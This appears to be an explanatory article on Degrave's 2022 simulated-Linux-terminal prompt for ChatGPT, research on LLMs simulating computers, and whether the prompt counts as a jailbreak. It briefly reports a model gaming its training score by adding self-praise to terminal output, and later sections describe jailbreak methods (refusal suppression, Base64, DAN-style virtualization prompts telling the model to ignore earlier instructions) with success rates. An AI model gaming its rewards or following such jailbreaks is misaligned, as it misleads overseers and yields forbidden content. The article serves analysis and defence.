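# Simulated Linux terminals and virtual machines as ChatGPT jailbreaks

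## Degrave's experiment of December 2022 and its imitators

In early December 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jonas Degrave published a short prompt that made ChatGPT respond as though it were a computer running Linux. Degrave typed commands, and ChatGPT replied with what a Linux machine might have printed, such as lists of files, the results of small programs, and even web pages. ChatGPT made up all of this text, with no Linux machine behind it. People copied the prompt within days. The episode matters to AI safety because it is an unusually clear example of a language model keeping up an imaginary environment, and because ChatGPT appeared to do things in that environment that it said it could not do when asked directly.

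### ChatGPT in its first week

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The model's context is the text available to it when it generates a reply, including the conversation so far.

A bare language model continues any text in any manner, so OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT further. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model on them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and adjusted ChatGPT to score well. Such further training, called safety training, teaches a model to act as a helpful assistant and to decline some requests.

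OpenAI admitted at launch that ChatGPT had learned the lesson imperfectly. It would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and it could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It was also already willing to play along with a pretense. In one of OpenAI's launch samples, a user asks about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then proposes to pretend that he did come and describes the visit.

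That week, ChatGPT could neither browse the web nor run code (OpenAI added both, as plugins, in March 2023). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, it turned away questions about current topics and cited its lack of internet access. It gave much the same account of itself in Slashdot's *What Does ChatGPT Say About Itself?* (2022). Such a reply is a capability disclaimer, in which the assistant says it cannot do something, rather than a policy refusal, in which it declines because the content is forbidden.

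A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. According to Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* (2023), users were finding jailbreaks for ChatGPT in early December 2022, including some that produced weapon instructions. Degrave asked for nothing like that, and it is debatable whether his prompt was a jailbreak.

### The prompt

A terminal is a text window in which a user types commands and a computer prints the results. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. An ordinary one stores files and executes programs using a physical computer's hardware. The one in ChatGPT existed only as text the model wrote, so "simulated terminal" is the more exact term. It means a conversation in which the model writes what a terminal would print, with no real computer executing the commands.

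Degrave learned the trick from Frederic Besse on the day he wrote about it, and he credits Besse at the start of his post, *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT*, on engraved.blog. The post is undated, but people were discussing it by 4 December.

The prompt is seven sentences of plain English. Degrave first assigns the role, "I want you to act as a Linux terminal", then explains that the user will type commands and the model will reply with what the terminal "should show". He asks for the text that running the commands would have produced, without asking the model to run them. This suits a language model because it is built to generate likely text.

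Next he tells the model to reply only with terminal output, inside one code block (the box in which ChatGPT displays program text), and not to write explanations. OpenAI had listed wordiness among ChatGPT's faults, along with a tendency to keep restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The ban on explanations leaves no room for that remark, or for a warning that no computer is attached.

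Degrave also forbids the model to type commands unless he tells it to. Terminal sessions in online tutorials alternate between commands and results, so a program that continues such a page would naturally write the user's next command too.

Degrave uses curly brackets, {like this}, to address the model in English, so he can ask for a change to the simulation without ending it. The prompt's last sentence gives the first command, `pwd`, which tells a Linux machine to print the name of the user's current directory (folder). ChatGPT's first reply is therefore a line of terminal output.

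### Inside the imaginary machine

That first reply placed Degrave in the root directory, the top of the file tree. His home directory was nearly empty, so he created a file of jokes there and asked to see it, and ChatGPT returned the jokes. Linux machines are stateful, meaning that what a user does at one step changes what later steps return. Degrave took the correct output as a sign that ChatGPT "seems to understand how filesystems work". A simpler explanation is sufficient for this step, since the model could copy the jokes from a few lines earlier in its context.

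*ChatGPT Clone*, a page in LangChain's manual, repeats Degrave's session on an OpenAI model and shows every command and output. LangChain is a toolkit for building software on language models. The page is a useful check on Degrave, partly because its makers had the model choose the most likely continuation at each point and gave it a general description of a helpful assistant and a memory of only the last two exchanges.

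By the time the user asked, in curly brackets, for a file of jokes, Degrave's instructions had dropped out of the context, including the one that explained the brackets. The model still acted as a terminal and filled the file by writing out the Linux commands a person would have used. Two exchanges that looked like a terminal session were apparently enough to keep the session going. Earlier in the run, while the model could still read the instructions, it broke them by repeating commands before giving their output and by typing an unrequested `pwd` after one change of directory.

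Degrave then tried programming. The virtual machine correctly ran a small Python calculation and listed the first ten prime numbers. He remarked that his prime-number program was very inefficient and took 30 seconds on his laptop but only about 10 in ChatGPT, so for some purposes the virtual machine was already the faster computer. The program in LangChain's re-run finds every prime below 3¹⁰ (59,049), then discards all but the first ten. A language model can write the familiar numbers from 2 to 29 without doing the work a real computer has to do, and Degrave's ten seconds were the time ChatGPT took to write a reply.

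Degrave next tested Docker, a program that runs other software in a sealed-off container with its own small Linux system. He wrote the instructions for a container, built it and ran it, and got the greeting he had asked for, "Hello from Docker". In LangChain's version of the command, a quotation mark inside the script opens and never closes. A real machine would have stopped with an error, but the model printed the greeting. This is better evidence that nothing was running than any of the correct answers, because the output matches what the user evidently meant rather than what the user typed.

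The simulated machines gave plausible replies about graphics cards that did not describe real hardware. When Degrave looked for a card, his machine had none. LangChain's run showed a GeForce GTX, with a temperature reading and a status display dated 15 May 2021.

Degrave then checked for an internet connection and was delighted to find one. The usual test is the command `ping`, which sends small packets of data to an address and times the replies. In LangChain's run, the output showed three replies from the BBC's site, each taking exactly 14.945 milliseconds. Times on a real network are hardly ever so regular. Degrave knew he had not reached the real internet. He called what he had found the "alt-internet" and described it as part of an alternative universe inside the language model.

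On the alt-internet, Degrave queried the latest version of PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, and got 1.12.1. That version came out on 5 August 2022, but he understood that ChatGPT's training data stopped in September 2021. He attributed the answer to the alternative universe. Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* suggested instead that the number dated from the summer in which OpenAI trained the model. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, finished training in early 2022.

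The further training that turned that model into ChatGPT may have included some later text. Or the model may have continued a familiar series of version numbers and happened to produce a real one. The post does not show which explanation is right. LangChain's later re-run of the same query returned 1.8.1, an older release than the one Degrave got, which a live lookup could not have returned.

Degrave used Lynx, a text-only browser, to look for other sites and then pointed the machine at ChatGPT's own address. The reply described a large language model named Assistant, trained by OpenAI and ready to receive messages. Degrave knew from chatting with ChatGPT that it also called itself Assistant. He sent this second Assistant a question in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, and got back a correct explanation of what artificial intelligence is.

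Degrave thought ChatGPT had inferred that a model like itself would be found at that address and should answer as ChatGPT would. He may be right, but the address contains both the company's name and the word "chat", and a reader who knew nothing of ChatGPT could guess much of this from those clues. LangChain's run does little to settle the question. Its developers had already told the model about an Assistant trained by OpenAI, and the model's version of the page was a generic welcome to "OpenAI Chat".

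Finally, Degrave sent the imaginary Assistant his original prompt, and the Assistant began to act as a Linux terminal. He now had a terminal inside a chatbot, on an internet inside a terminal, inside ChatGPT. A single model wrote all of these layers, each as text quoted within other text. In LangChain's re-run, the innermost terminal gave its location as `/current/working/directory`, which reads like a placeholder. The imitation had become less convincing by that depth, at least in that run.

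### Copies and coverage

The post found a large audience that could try the experiment. ChatGPT passed one million users on 5 December, according to a tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Gernsbacher's *ChatGPT In the News*. The nested machine had come up a day earlier on the forum MetaFilter, in a thread about *ChatGPT* (2022). Other users there had arrived at much the same technique without Linux, asking the chatbot to pretend to be a computer playing a text adventure, a game in which the player types actions and reads what happens.

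Early commentators mostly understood that ChatGPT was making the machine up. The blog post *Computers inside computers inside computers…* (2022), also from 4 December, credited Besse and marvelled at a file system that had not existed until the user asked for it and, by most definitions, still did not exist. It disliked the "casual anthropomorphizing" in the article about the trick. The complaint is fair if it was aimed at Degrave, who writes of "the imagined universe of ChatGPT's mind".

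The programmer Simon Willison linked to the post the next day in *Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT* (2022). He called the results "surprisingly realistic" and used the word "hallucinate" for the replies from the imaginary Assistant. Changelog's news podcast for programmers led with the experiment in *Building a VM inside ChatGPT, Advent of Code 2022, webdev Liam Neeson* (2022). On 10 December, a writer for Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, described "a complete Linux virtual machine" in the model's imagination, but added that it was not a real Linux system and warned readers not to fall for the hype.

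The prompt travelled furthest through a list. On the afternoon of 5 December the developer Fatih Kadir Akın (2022), in *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*, put two prompts online that he had found to work well. The first was "Act as a Linux Terminal", which is Degrave's text with some of the capitals missing. The second turned ChatGPT into a translator. ChatGPT did not yet keep a history of past conversations, and Akın wanted somewhere to store his prompts, as prompts.chat, the collection's present website, tells the story. (The site puts this two weeks after ChatGPT's announcement. It was five days.)

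Other people soon added to the list. A later version of *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* cites Degrave's post as the reference for the terminal entry and includes a JavaScript console prompt that reuses his wording almost line for line, as well as one for a text-only Excel sheet. His phrasing also appears in prompts that don't imitate a machine. The translator, pronunciation coach and plagiarism checker prompts all follow the same pattern: a role, an order to reply with only one kind of text, a ban on explanations, and a first input. The collection, now called prompts.chat (2022), has more than 143,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and describes itself as the first prompt library.

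By February 2023, Wikipedia's article listed emulating a Linux system among the things ChatGPT could do, along with simulating a chat room and a cash machine. Some people took the idea more literally than Degrave had. The July 2023 blog post *In The Future, ChatGPT Could Be The Cloud* gives a lightly edited copy of the prompt as a way to "create a stateful machine" and presents this as ChatGPT's "true power in virtualisation". Virtualisation shares out real computing power, which the simulated machine did not have.

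Others changed the wording. A version that the GitHub user pandaninjas last edited in January 2023 keeps Degrave's sentences and adds two polite requests. It asks the model to pretend there is a file system, "even though I understand you cannot truly write to the disk", and to emulate network traffic, with a similar concession. Pandaninjas gives no reason for these concessions, but seems to have been getting disclaimers about what the model could do and decided to agree with them in advance.

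## How a language model keeps up an imaginary computer

Pandaninjas was right that ChatGPT could not write to a disk. Creating a file in a simulated terminal only adds a few lines to the conversation. If the user later asks to see the file, the model has to reproduce its contents from those lines.

### A machine made of text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next:

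P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens in the context. The software around the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A directory listing of 40 tokens takes 40 rounds. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer argues that next-token prediction alone is enough to make a language model a kind of computer that users program in plain language.

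*From Tokens to States* (2026) compares a language model with an ordinary simulator, which has a state, such as the contents of a disk, and a rule for how each action changes it. In a language model, the state is the sequence of tokens in the context, and the rule is to add each chosen token to the end. The model also computes internal values for each token, but it can always recompute them from the text. The same model writes both the computer's replies and the user's actions, which is why Degrave had to forbid ChatGPT to type commands of its own.

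A simulated file lasts only while the text that created it is in the context. LangChain's re-run gave the model only the last two exchanges, so a file made three commands earlier was gone unless a later reply had printed it again.

The model also has to use the text correctly. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file called `report.txt`. The deletion prints nothing, but any later attempt to read the file should fail. In a simulated terminal, the file's contents may still be in the context, a few lines above the delete command. The model has to work out from that command that the file can no longer be read.

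### Radford Neal's session

On 4 December 2022 the statistician Radford Neal tried more than eighty commands on ChatGPT, using his own wording for the prompt. His transcript is more informative than Degrave's post because it includes many failures.

The best result involved a one-line C program that printed "ho ho". Neal passed its text through `tr h g`, a command that replaces every h with a g, then compiled the altered program and ran it. ChatGPT printed "go go". That output appeared nowhere earlier in the conversation, so the model could not have copied it. Neal made another copy of this program and, more than a dozen commands later, moved it to a new directory. ChatGPT correctly gave a "No such file or directory" error when he ran it from the old location and correctly printed "go go" when he ran it from the new one.

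Other replies were wrong:

| What Neal asked for | ChatGPT's reply | A real Linux machine |
|---|---|---|
| The number of bytes in a file containing "hi there" | 10 | 9 |
| The numbers from 7 to 22 that contain a 1 | 11, 17, 21 | 10 to 19, and 21 |
| 5 + 7, written in base 5 | 12, then 32 | 22 |
| A countdown from 7 that skips its second number | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 4, 3 |

Each wrong reply has the right form. In the second row, the command `seq 7 22 | grep 1` prints eleven numbers in a real shell. ChatGPT printed only three, all containing a 1. The countdown leaves out a number, but the wrong one. Getting these replies exactly right takes several small steps, and the model had to answer without writing those steps down.

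Neal's calendar for 1926 failed in the same way. January to May are correct, but June starts on a Monday instead of a Tuesday. To get this right, the model has to carry the weekday over from the end of one month to the start of the next.

One sequence of commands shows that ChatGPT was not reading stored files. Neal put the letters A, X, T and H into files named a, b, c and d, and ChatGPT printed and sorted them correctly. He then asked for the files in a different order, with some repeated, and got "AA", "CT", "B", "HD" and "HD", which mixed file names with contents. When he asked for the same thing sorted, ChatGPT returned those strings in alphabetical order. He then repeated the original, simpler command, and ChatGPT returned the correct letters.

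A real machine would have read the four files each time. ChatGPT seems to have based the sorted list on its earlier mistake. So the model could follow changes to a file and work out new results from them, sometimes over many commands, but nothing ensured that its replies were consistent.

### Why the prime numbers came so quickly

ChatGPT seemed to find primes faster than Degrave's laptop because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes (somewhat more as the context grows), so the time a reply takes depends mainly on its length. The reply would have taken about as long if the program had tested 59 billion numbers instead of 59,000.

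A laptop can easily outperform ChatGPT on other tasks. It can print the numbers from 1 to 100,000 almost at once, while ChatGPT would have had to write them token by token and would have run out of context before finishing. If Degrave had asked for ten twenty-digit primes from an unfamiliar range, ChatGPT would probably have given a wrong answer quickly.

### The PyTorch puzzle

When Degrave asked for the latest version of PyTorch, he got 1.12.1, which is harder to explain. That version was too new to be in the training data, but it was also out of date. PyTorch counted the changes in version 1.13 "since 1.12.1" and released it in late October 2022, so a real query in December would have returned 1.13.

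The remaining explanations are a lucky guess or later text in ChatGPT's further training. A guess would only have had to be a few series ahead, since the current version in September 2021 was in the 1.9 series and a new series came out every few months. But 1.12.1 was the newest version from August to October 2022, the last months before ChatGPT's release, and conversations that OpenAI collected then could have mentioned it.

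Later text seems the more likely source because the number fits those months so well, but a single reply isn't enough to be sure. Asking the same question fifty times would have helped, because a model that had learned the number should keep returning it, while one that was guessing would give varied answers, including some versions that never existed.

### How accurate is simulated execution?

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic measurement of how well GPT-4 could simulate text games. They recorded 76,369 steps from 31 small games about everyday science, with the complete state of the game before and after each step. They then gave GPT-4 the state before a step, the player's action and the rules, and asked for the next state.

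On steps that changed something, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of a player's action, such as a tap turning on (up to 77.1%), than what then happens by itself, such as a cup filling with water (up to 49.7%). Many errors involved arithmetic, as Neal's had. The paper's warning that accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps comes from a calculation, 0.599 to the tenth power, which assumes that every step changes something and that errors are independent.

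Training can improve a model's simulation a great deal. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model with only 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) came close to GPT-4's overall score on the same games after training with a simple right-or-wrong reward, though it still trailed GPT-4 on steps that changed the state of the game.

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, on what programs do when they run. The team executed more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables after each line. The model learned to predict these records, and it scores 94.3% on CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what short Python programs return. When it traces a program, it writes each intermediate state into its context before going on. It would handle Neal's countdown by listing the variables at every pass through the loop.

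*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where this model still fails. Using the model's line-by-line traces, Rahmani measured 85.0% accuracy on the same test. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the outputs but were involved in 73% of the wrong answers. In a controlled test, the model made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data. On text, its accuracy fell from 75% with two operations to 25% with five.

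Rahmani says the model can fail to find "-." inside "a-.-.b" because of tokenization. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone but are split differently inside the longer string. ChatGPT's wrong byte count may have a similar cause, since the model receives text as tokens rather than individual characters.

Rahmani also had the model track five variables through long series of swaps. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because the model miscopied the next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. In a terminal the user supplies the commands, which should help. But the Code World Model writes out every variable after every step, while a terminal doesn't show most of the machine's state.

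*ScratchWorld* (2026) had seven models predict the final state of a program after up to 20 steps, without showing them the correct states in between. From 2 to 20 steps, average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on the full state and by 14.2 points on its hidden parts. Each model predicted the entire state exactly in between 38% and 62% of cases.

Good simulated terminals are now useful to AI developers because AI agents can train in them. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models on more than 10 million recorded sessions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments. They also built a test from 2,170 moments in real sessions. At each moment, a model predicts what the environment returns next, and a second model compares the prediction with the real output. File contents that the session determines must match exactly, while a time or a process number only has to be plausible.

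On the terminal part, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.18 out of 100, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model 57.73 and GPT-5.4 53.69. These scores are average marks for qualities such as format and factual accuracy, not the percentage of replies that were right. During training, the Qwen model learned to raise its marks by adding remarks to the terminal output about how well the operation had gone, so the team changed the scoring to stop it.

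Long and colleagues gave the model something closer to a real disk: a separate record of the current state, which their system updates after each command. The system also has a reference book of how the environment behaves, compiled from old sessions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, the terminal score on the Qwen test rose from 55.76 to 60.06 with the record-keeping software alone, and to 65.42 when the reference book was added.

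A simulation can be coherent and still be badly wrong about the world it imitates, as the researchers found with ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An AI player completed 97% of its tasks when an ordinary prompted model simulated the game, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. In one case, the player used a `put` command that the game does not support. The model's output showed the object in place, and its later output stayed consistent with that error. With the record and reference book, the player completed 88% of tasks in simulation and 85% on replay.

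### Decoys for intruders

Security teams sometimes set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that attracts intruders and records what they do. A simulated terminal is an obvious candidate because an intruder's commands never actually run. McKee and Noever proposed this in *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (January 2023), using a prompt almost identical to Degrave's. They adapted it to Windows, the Mac and a programming notebook, and demonstrated ten tasks. They estimated that ChatGPT could retain its instructions for about 8,000 tokens, enough to occupy an intruder for hours. They did not measure how often its replies were right.

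*ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models imitate a Linux machine, using 1,032 sequences of three commands that an intruder might use to look around. It compared 23 language-model set-ups with Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that relies on scripted responses. A reply counted as authentic if it matched a real machine's output in meaning, type of information and form. The best models' replies were authentic 30% of the time, against 17% for Cowrie. The models' replies were also far more useful to an intruder, scoring up to 3.24 out of 5, against 0.66 for Cowrie.

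Cowrie's replies were consistent across all three commands in 45% of the sequences that could be scored, compared with 7% to 21% for the language models. The test is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers fixed all three commands in advance, and the later ones can name a device from the real machine. A model that invented a different device in its first reply then has little chance of staying consistent. A separate record of the machine's state might also have helped the models, but none of them had one.

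Small models can do well if they are trained on the machine they imitate. In *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, Ragsdale and Boppana (2026) compared replies to 1,000 commands with real output, character by character, on a scale where 1 means identical text. Cowrie scored 0.354, and GPT-4o-mini, given a description of the machine, scored 0.488. Five models with 60 to 600 million parameters, trained on a million recorded commands from that machine, averaged 0.789. They reached 0.808 when they could copy the fixed parts of the output from stored templates. Each command was tested separately, so the scores don't measure whether the models would remember a file.

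### Real machines, outside and inside the model

ChatGPT can now use a real Linux machine. The model writes code, a separate computer runs it, and the results go back into the context. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, a blog post about an early version, describes real running processes and a README file with a welcome to "a sandboxed Unix OS". As long as the machine keeps running, a file stays on its disk even after the text that created it has left the context.

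The real machine reported 8 exabytes (8 billion gigabytes) of disk space, which the blogger assumed was wrong. Degrave's simulated machine never printed anything so implausible. A better way to tell a real machine from a simulated one is to ask for something a model can't guess, such as the checksum of a long random string, and check the answer on another computer.

In March 2026 the company Percepta put a working computer inside a model. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, that runs C programs for millions of steps without calling any outside tool. According to *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (@austegard.com), Percepta compiled a program interpreter into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. An ordinary language model gets its idea of how computers behave from text.

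Memory is the difficult part. A transformer scores each earlier token and draws mostly on those with the highest scores. An ordinary model can mix up several sources this way, which may be what happened to Neal's four files. Percepta's design places memory addresses on a parabola so that the right one always scores highest. For example, if address i has the coordinates (2i, −i²) and a request for address q has the coordinates (q, 1), multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives a score of 2qi − i². This equals q² − (q − i)², which is highest exactly when i = q.

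The same geometry lets the model find the winner without checking every earlier token, so long programs still run fast. *The Internalization of Computation*, a commentary on the work, reports a speed of 33,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor and says the system solved an extremely hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At that speed, three minutes is about six million tokens. The memory is still a sequence of tokens, as it was in Degrave's terminal, but here the model can retrieve a value from it exactly.

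## Why the terminal frame changed what ChatGPT refused

Degrave's prompt removed a capability disclaimer, since ChatGPT wrote him web pages instead of telling him that it couldn't browse. His session doesn't show whether the prompt would also have removed a policy refusal, because he never asked for anything forbidden.

### Disclaimers and refusals

A prompt that removes a capability disclaimer doesn't give the model a new capability. ChatGPT still couldn't browse, so the web pages it showed were imaginary, and the user lost an accurate warning. But if a user gets past a policy refusal, the forbidden content is as usable as it would be anywhere else, even if it is burglary advice in an imaginary file.

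Users could remove the disclaimer without a terminal. In ChatGPT's first week, some told it that browsing was enabled, and it began to make up results instead of saying that it had no internet connection. People also got past policy refusals without a terminal, for instance by asking for the forbidden material as a poem or a scene between two characters.

### Was it a jailbreak?

People who tried the prompt that week disagreed about what to call it. One blogger who was testing jailbreaks on 5 December got the virtual machine to work and was astonished by it, but thought it did not directly bypass any safety features.

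*Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, a post from the same month by the AI safety company Aligned AI, takes the opposite view. It lists creating a virtual machine among the public's successful attempts to get around OpenAI's guardrails, along with getting instructions for making weapons and illegal drugs. It also discusses the prompt as a possible way for an AI to get "out of the box", or escape confinement, which is an old worry in AI safety. But ChatGPT was only sending text to a user, as in every other conversation. The post gives no example of anyone obtaining forbidden content through the terminal.

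Schulhoff's *Jailbreaking*, a page of the online guide Learn Prompting, classifies Degrave's experiment as "sudo mode". On Linux, `sudo` runs a command with an administrator's powers, and a sudo-mode prompt tries to convince ChatGPT that the user has special authority. Schulhoff describes a simulated terminal "with elevated privileges" that carries out commands ChatGPT normally rejects. Degrave's prompt doesn't mention privileges, though. Schulhoff's example of a rejected command is opening a website. Similarly, in the guide's first example of a jailbreak, the user gets ChatGPT to guess about a future event after it has said that it can't know.

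Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. OpenAI presumably trained ChatGPT to admit that it couldn't browse, so a prompt that stops it from admitting this is a jailbreak in a broad sense. But in that sense, a request for a story set next year could be one too. If the word covers only prompts that elicit forbidden content, neither Aligned AI nor Schulhoff shows that Degrave's prompt was a jailbreak.

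### Two ways for safety training to fail

There are still reasons to think that a terminal frame could weaken policy refusals. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to predict text and follow instructions as well as to be safe. These aims usually agree. A jailbreak sets them against each other, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or by writing something very unlikely. Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training method. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, the quantity that training tries to increase is roughly

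score = rating of the reply − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The rating comes from a model of human preferences, like the one OpenAI built for ChatGPT. The other two terms stop the model from forgetting how to write. They also keep it close to a program that continues any text in the most likely way, and an apology is not a likely thing to find in the middle of a terminal session.

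Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests, using pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests. It answered 22% when the prompt made it start with an enthusiastic opening, but only 6% when the opening was a plain greeting. When the prompt banned apologies and other phrases common in refusals, GPT-4 answered 25%. When the prompt reversed those rules, it answered none.

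Degrave's prompt resembles a mild form of both. His ban on explanations applies to most refusals, and once ChatGPT has opened the code block he asked for, a file listing is a much more likely continuation than an apology.

The terminal format takes away the usual wording of a refusal, but ChatGPT can still refuse with an error message. It gave Neal a "No such file or directory" error when he looked for a program in the wrong place. It could have answered a forbidden command with "Permission denied" without breaking any of Degrave's rules.

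Mismatched generalization arises because a language model learns from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, which encodes text as a random-looking string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when the researchers encoded them and asked for encoded replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoding.

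Something similar may apply to terminals. The internet is full of terminal sessions for the model to learn from, but OpenAI's trainers probably wrote few conversations in which the assistant refused a request while pretending to be a computer. As with Base64, the frame can only affect a model that is capable enough to keep simulating a terminal.

None of the 30 methods that Wei and colleagues tested uses a terminal. In the closest ones, the user asks for a reply in the form of a Wikipedia article or in JSON, the data format Degrave used to write to his imaginary Assistant.

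| Method | Harmful requests GPT-4 answered | Harmful requests Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| Reply as a Wikipedia article | 38% | 0% |
| Reply in JSON style | 34% | 9% |
| Strongest combination of methods | 94% | 81% |

The Wikipedia result is the most relevant because Degrave also had ChatGPT write web pages as they might have appeared. It suggests that this part of his experiment could have got past policy refusals in some models. The result depends heavily on the model, since Claude's rate was 0%, and the 38% rate represents only 12 answers to 32 requests.

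GPT-3.5 Turbo is closer to the ChatGPT that Degrave used. Two role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website got it to answer 97% of the requests. Degrave's prompt is also a kind of role play, but it describes a computer and does not mention rules. Wei and colleagues compare the website's prompts to DAN ("do anything now"), a character whom users described as free from OpenAI's rules.

### Imaginary machines among real jailbreaks

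For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way.

One of the datasets was Akın's *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*. Two of the researchers sorted it by hand and counted only 2 of its 166 prompts as jailbreaks. They mention the Linux terminal as one of the collection's roles, alongside an English translator and a storyteller, which suggests that they didn't count the terminal prompt as a jailbreak.

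Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording. They named one group "Virtualization" because its prompts set up a fictional world in which the model acts as a virtual machine, and put the rest of the attack inside that world. The group contained nine of the 666 jailbreak prompts they analyzed from the months up to May 2023, all very similar to one another. The first appeared on 28 February 2023, almost three months after Degrave's post, and the last on 7 May. They averaged about 850 tokens, several times the length of Degrave's prompt.

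These prompts were probably less like Degrave's than their name suggests. The ten terms most typical of the group include "dan", "format" and "world", but not "Linux", "terminal" or "machine". The DAN character seems to have been at least as important as any imaginary computer. "Virtualization" had also become a general term for this sort of nested pretense. Daniel Kang and colleagues, whom Shen and colleagues cite, borrowed the word from computer security in February 2023 to name one of their own methods for bypassing the safeguards.

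The most typical prompt in the group that Shen and colleagues call "Advanced" asks ChatGPT to imitate a special developer's version of itself inside a virtual machine. With the group's most effective prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 99.4% of forbidden questions and GPT-4 answered 98.9%. But the typical prompt also tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and gives it a long list of new rules. Testing that prompt without the virtual machine would show whether the virtual machine made a difference.

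These percentages are attack success rates, the share of forbidden questions that a model answers when a given jailbreak is used. Shen and colleagues took 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy banned and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. They combined the questions with prompts from the 11 largest groups and tested six models on 107,250 samples each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. ChatGLM judged whether each reply answered the question, and it agreed with human judges about 90% of the time.

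On average, GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the questions with a jailbreak and 41.0% without one. The second figure is high because ChatGPT readily did some things that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

| Scenario | GPT-3.5, no jailbreak | GPT-3.5, average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |

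Jailbreaks greatly increased how often GPT-3.5 answered questions about fraud and other crimes, which it usually refused without them. It rarely refused questions about legal opinions and lobbying, and for those the added text even seems to have been counterproductive. A test of whether a terminal frame overcomes policy refusals therefore needs questions that the model reliably refuses.

Shen and colleagues chart the Virtualization group's results but don't give an overall success rate for it. The averages in the table cover all the large groups, so they can't be attributed to imaginary machines alone.

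In a clearer case from March 2023, a user got GPT-4 to answer forbidden questions by having it simulate another language model, though that prompt also disguised the request. A simulation can evidently be part of a working jailbreak, but it's much less clear that Degrave's short prompt would have been enough without the other tricks.

### Defences and their costs

OpenAI responded to the first jailbreaks within days. By 5 December 2022, ChatGPT refused simple requests to switch to an unrestricted mode, but a longer request for a mode with a different name still worked. In February 2023, Schulhoff noted that older versions of ChatGPT had been more susceptible to the jailbreaks in the guide.

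Blocking one kind of prompt at a time has two drawbacks, and Wei and colleagues found both in Claude v1.3. Anthropic, its developer, seems to have trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak the researchers tried failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request that used the same role play. Other methods still worked, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one got Claude to answer.

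Aligned AI proposed a separate language model that would check every prompt before ChatGPT received it. In the company's test, ChatGPT did the checking itself. The company asked it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, and told it that some prompts came from malicious hackers. It had to answer yes or no and then explain its decision. If the answer was no, the user would get an error message.

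This evaluator rejected both a request for burglary advice in verse and Degrave's prompt. Its output gave three reasons for rejecting Degrave's prompt: the user might be trying to get into a computer system through the AI, the ban on explanations might hide the user's intentions, and hackers use curly brackets to avoid detection. Aligned AI called this response "surprisingly good", but the explanation is mistaken because there was no computer to get into and the brackets hid nothing. Readers also pointed out that the evaluator gave its answer before its reasons, so the reasons could only justify a decision already made.

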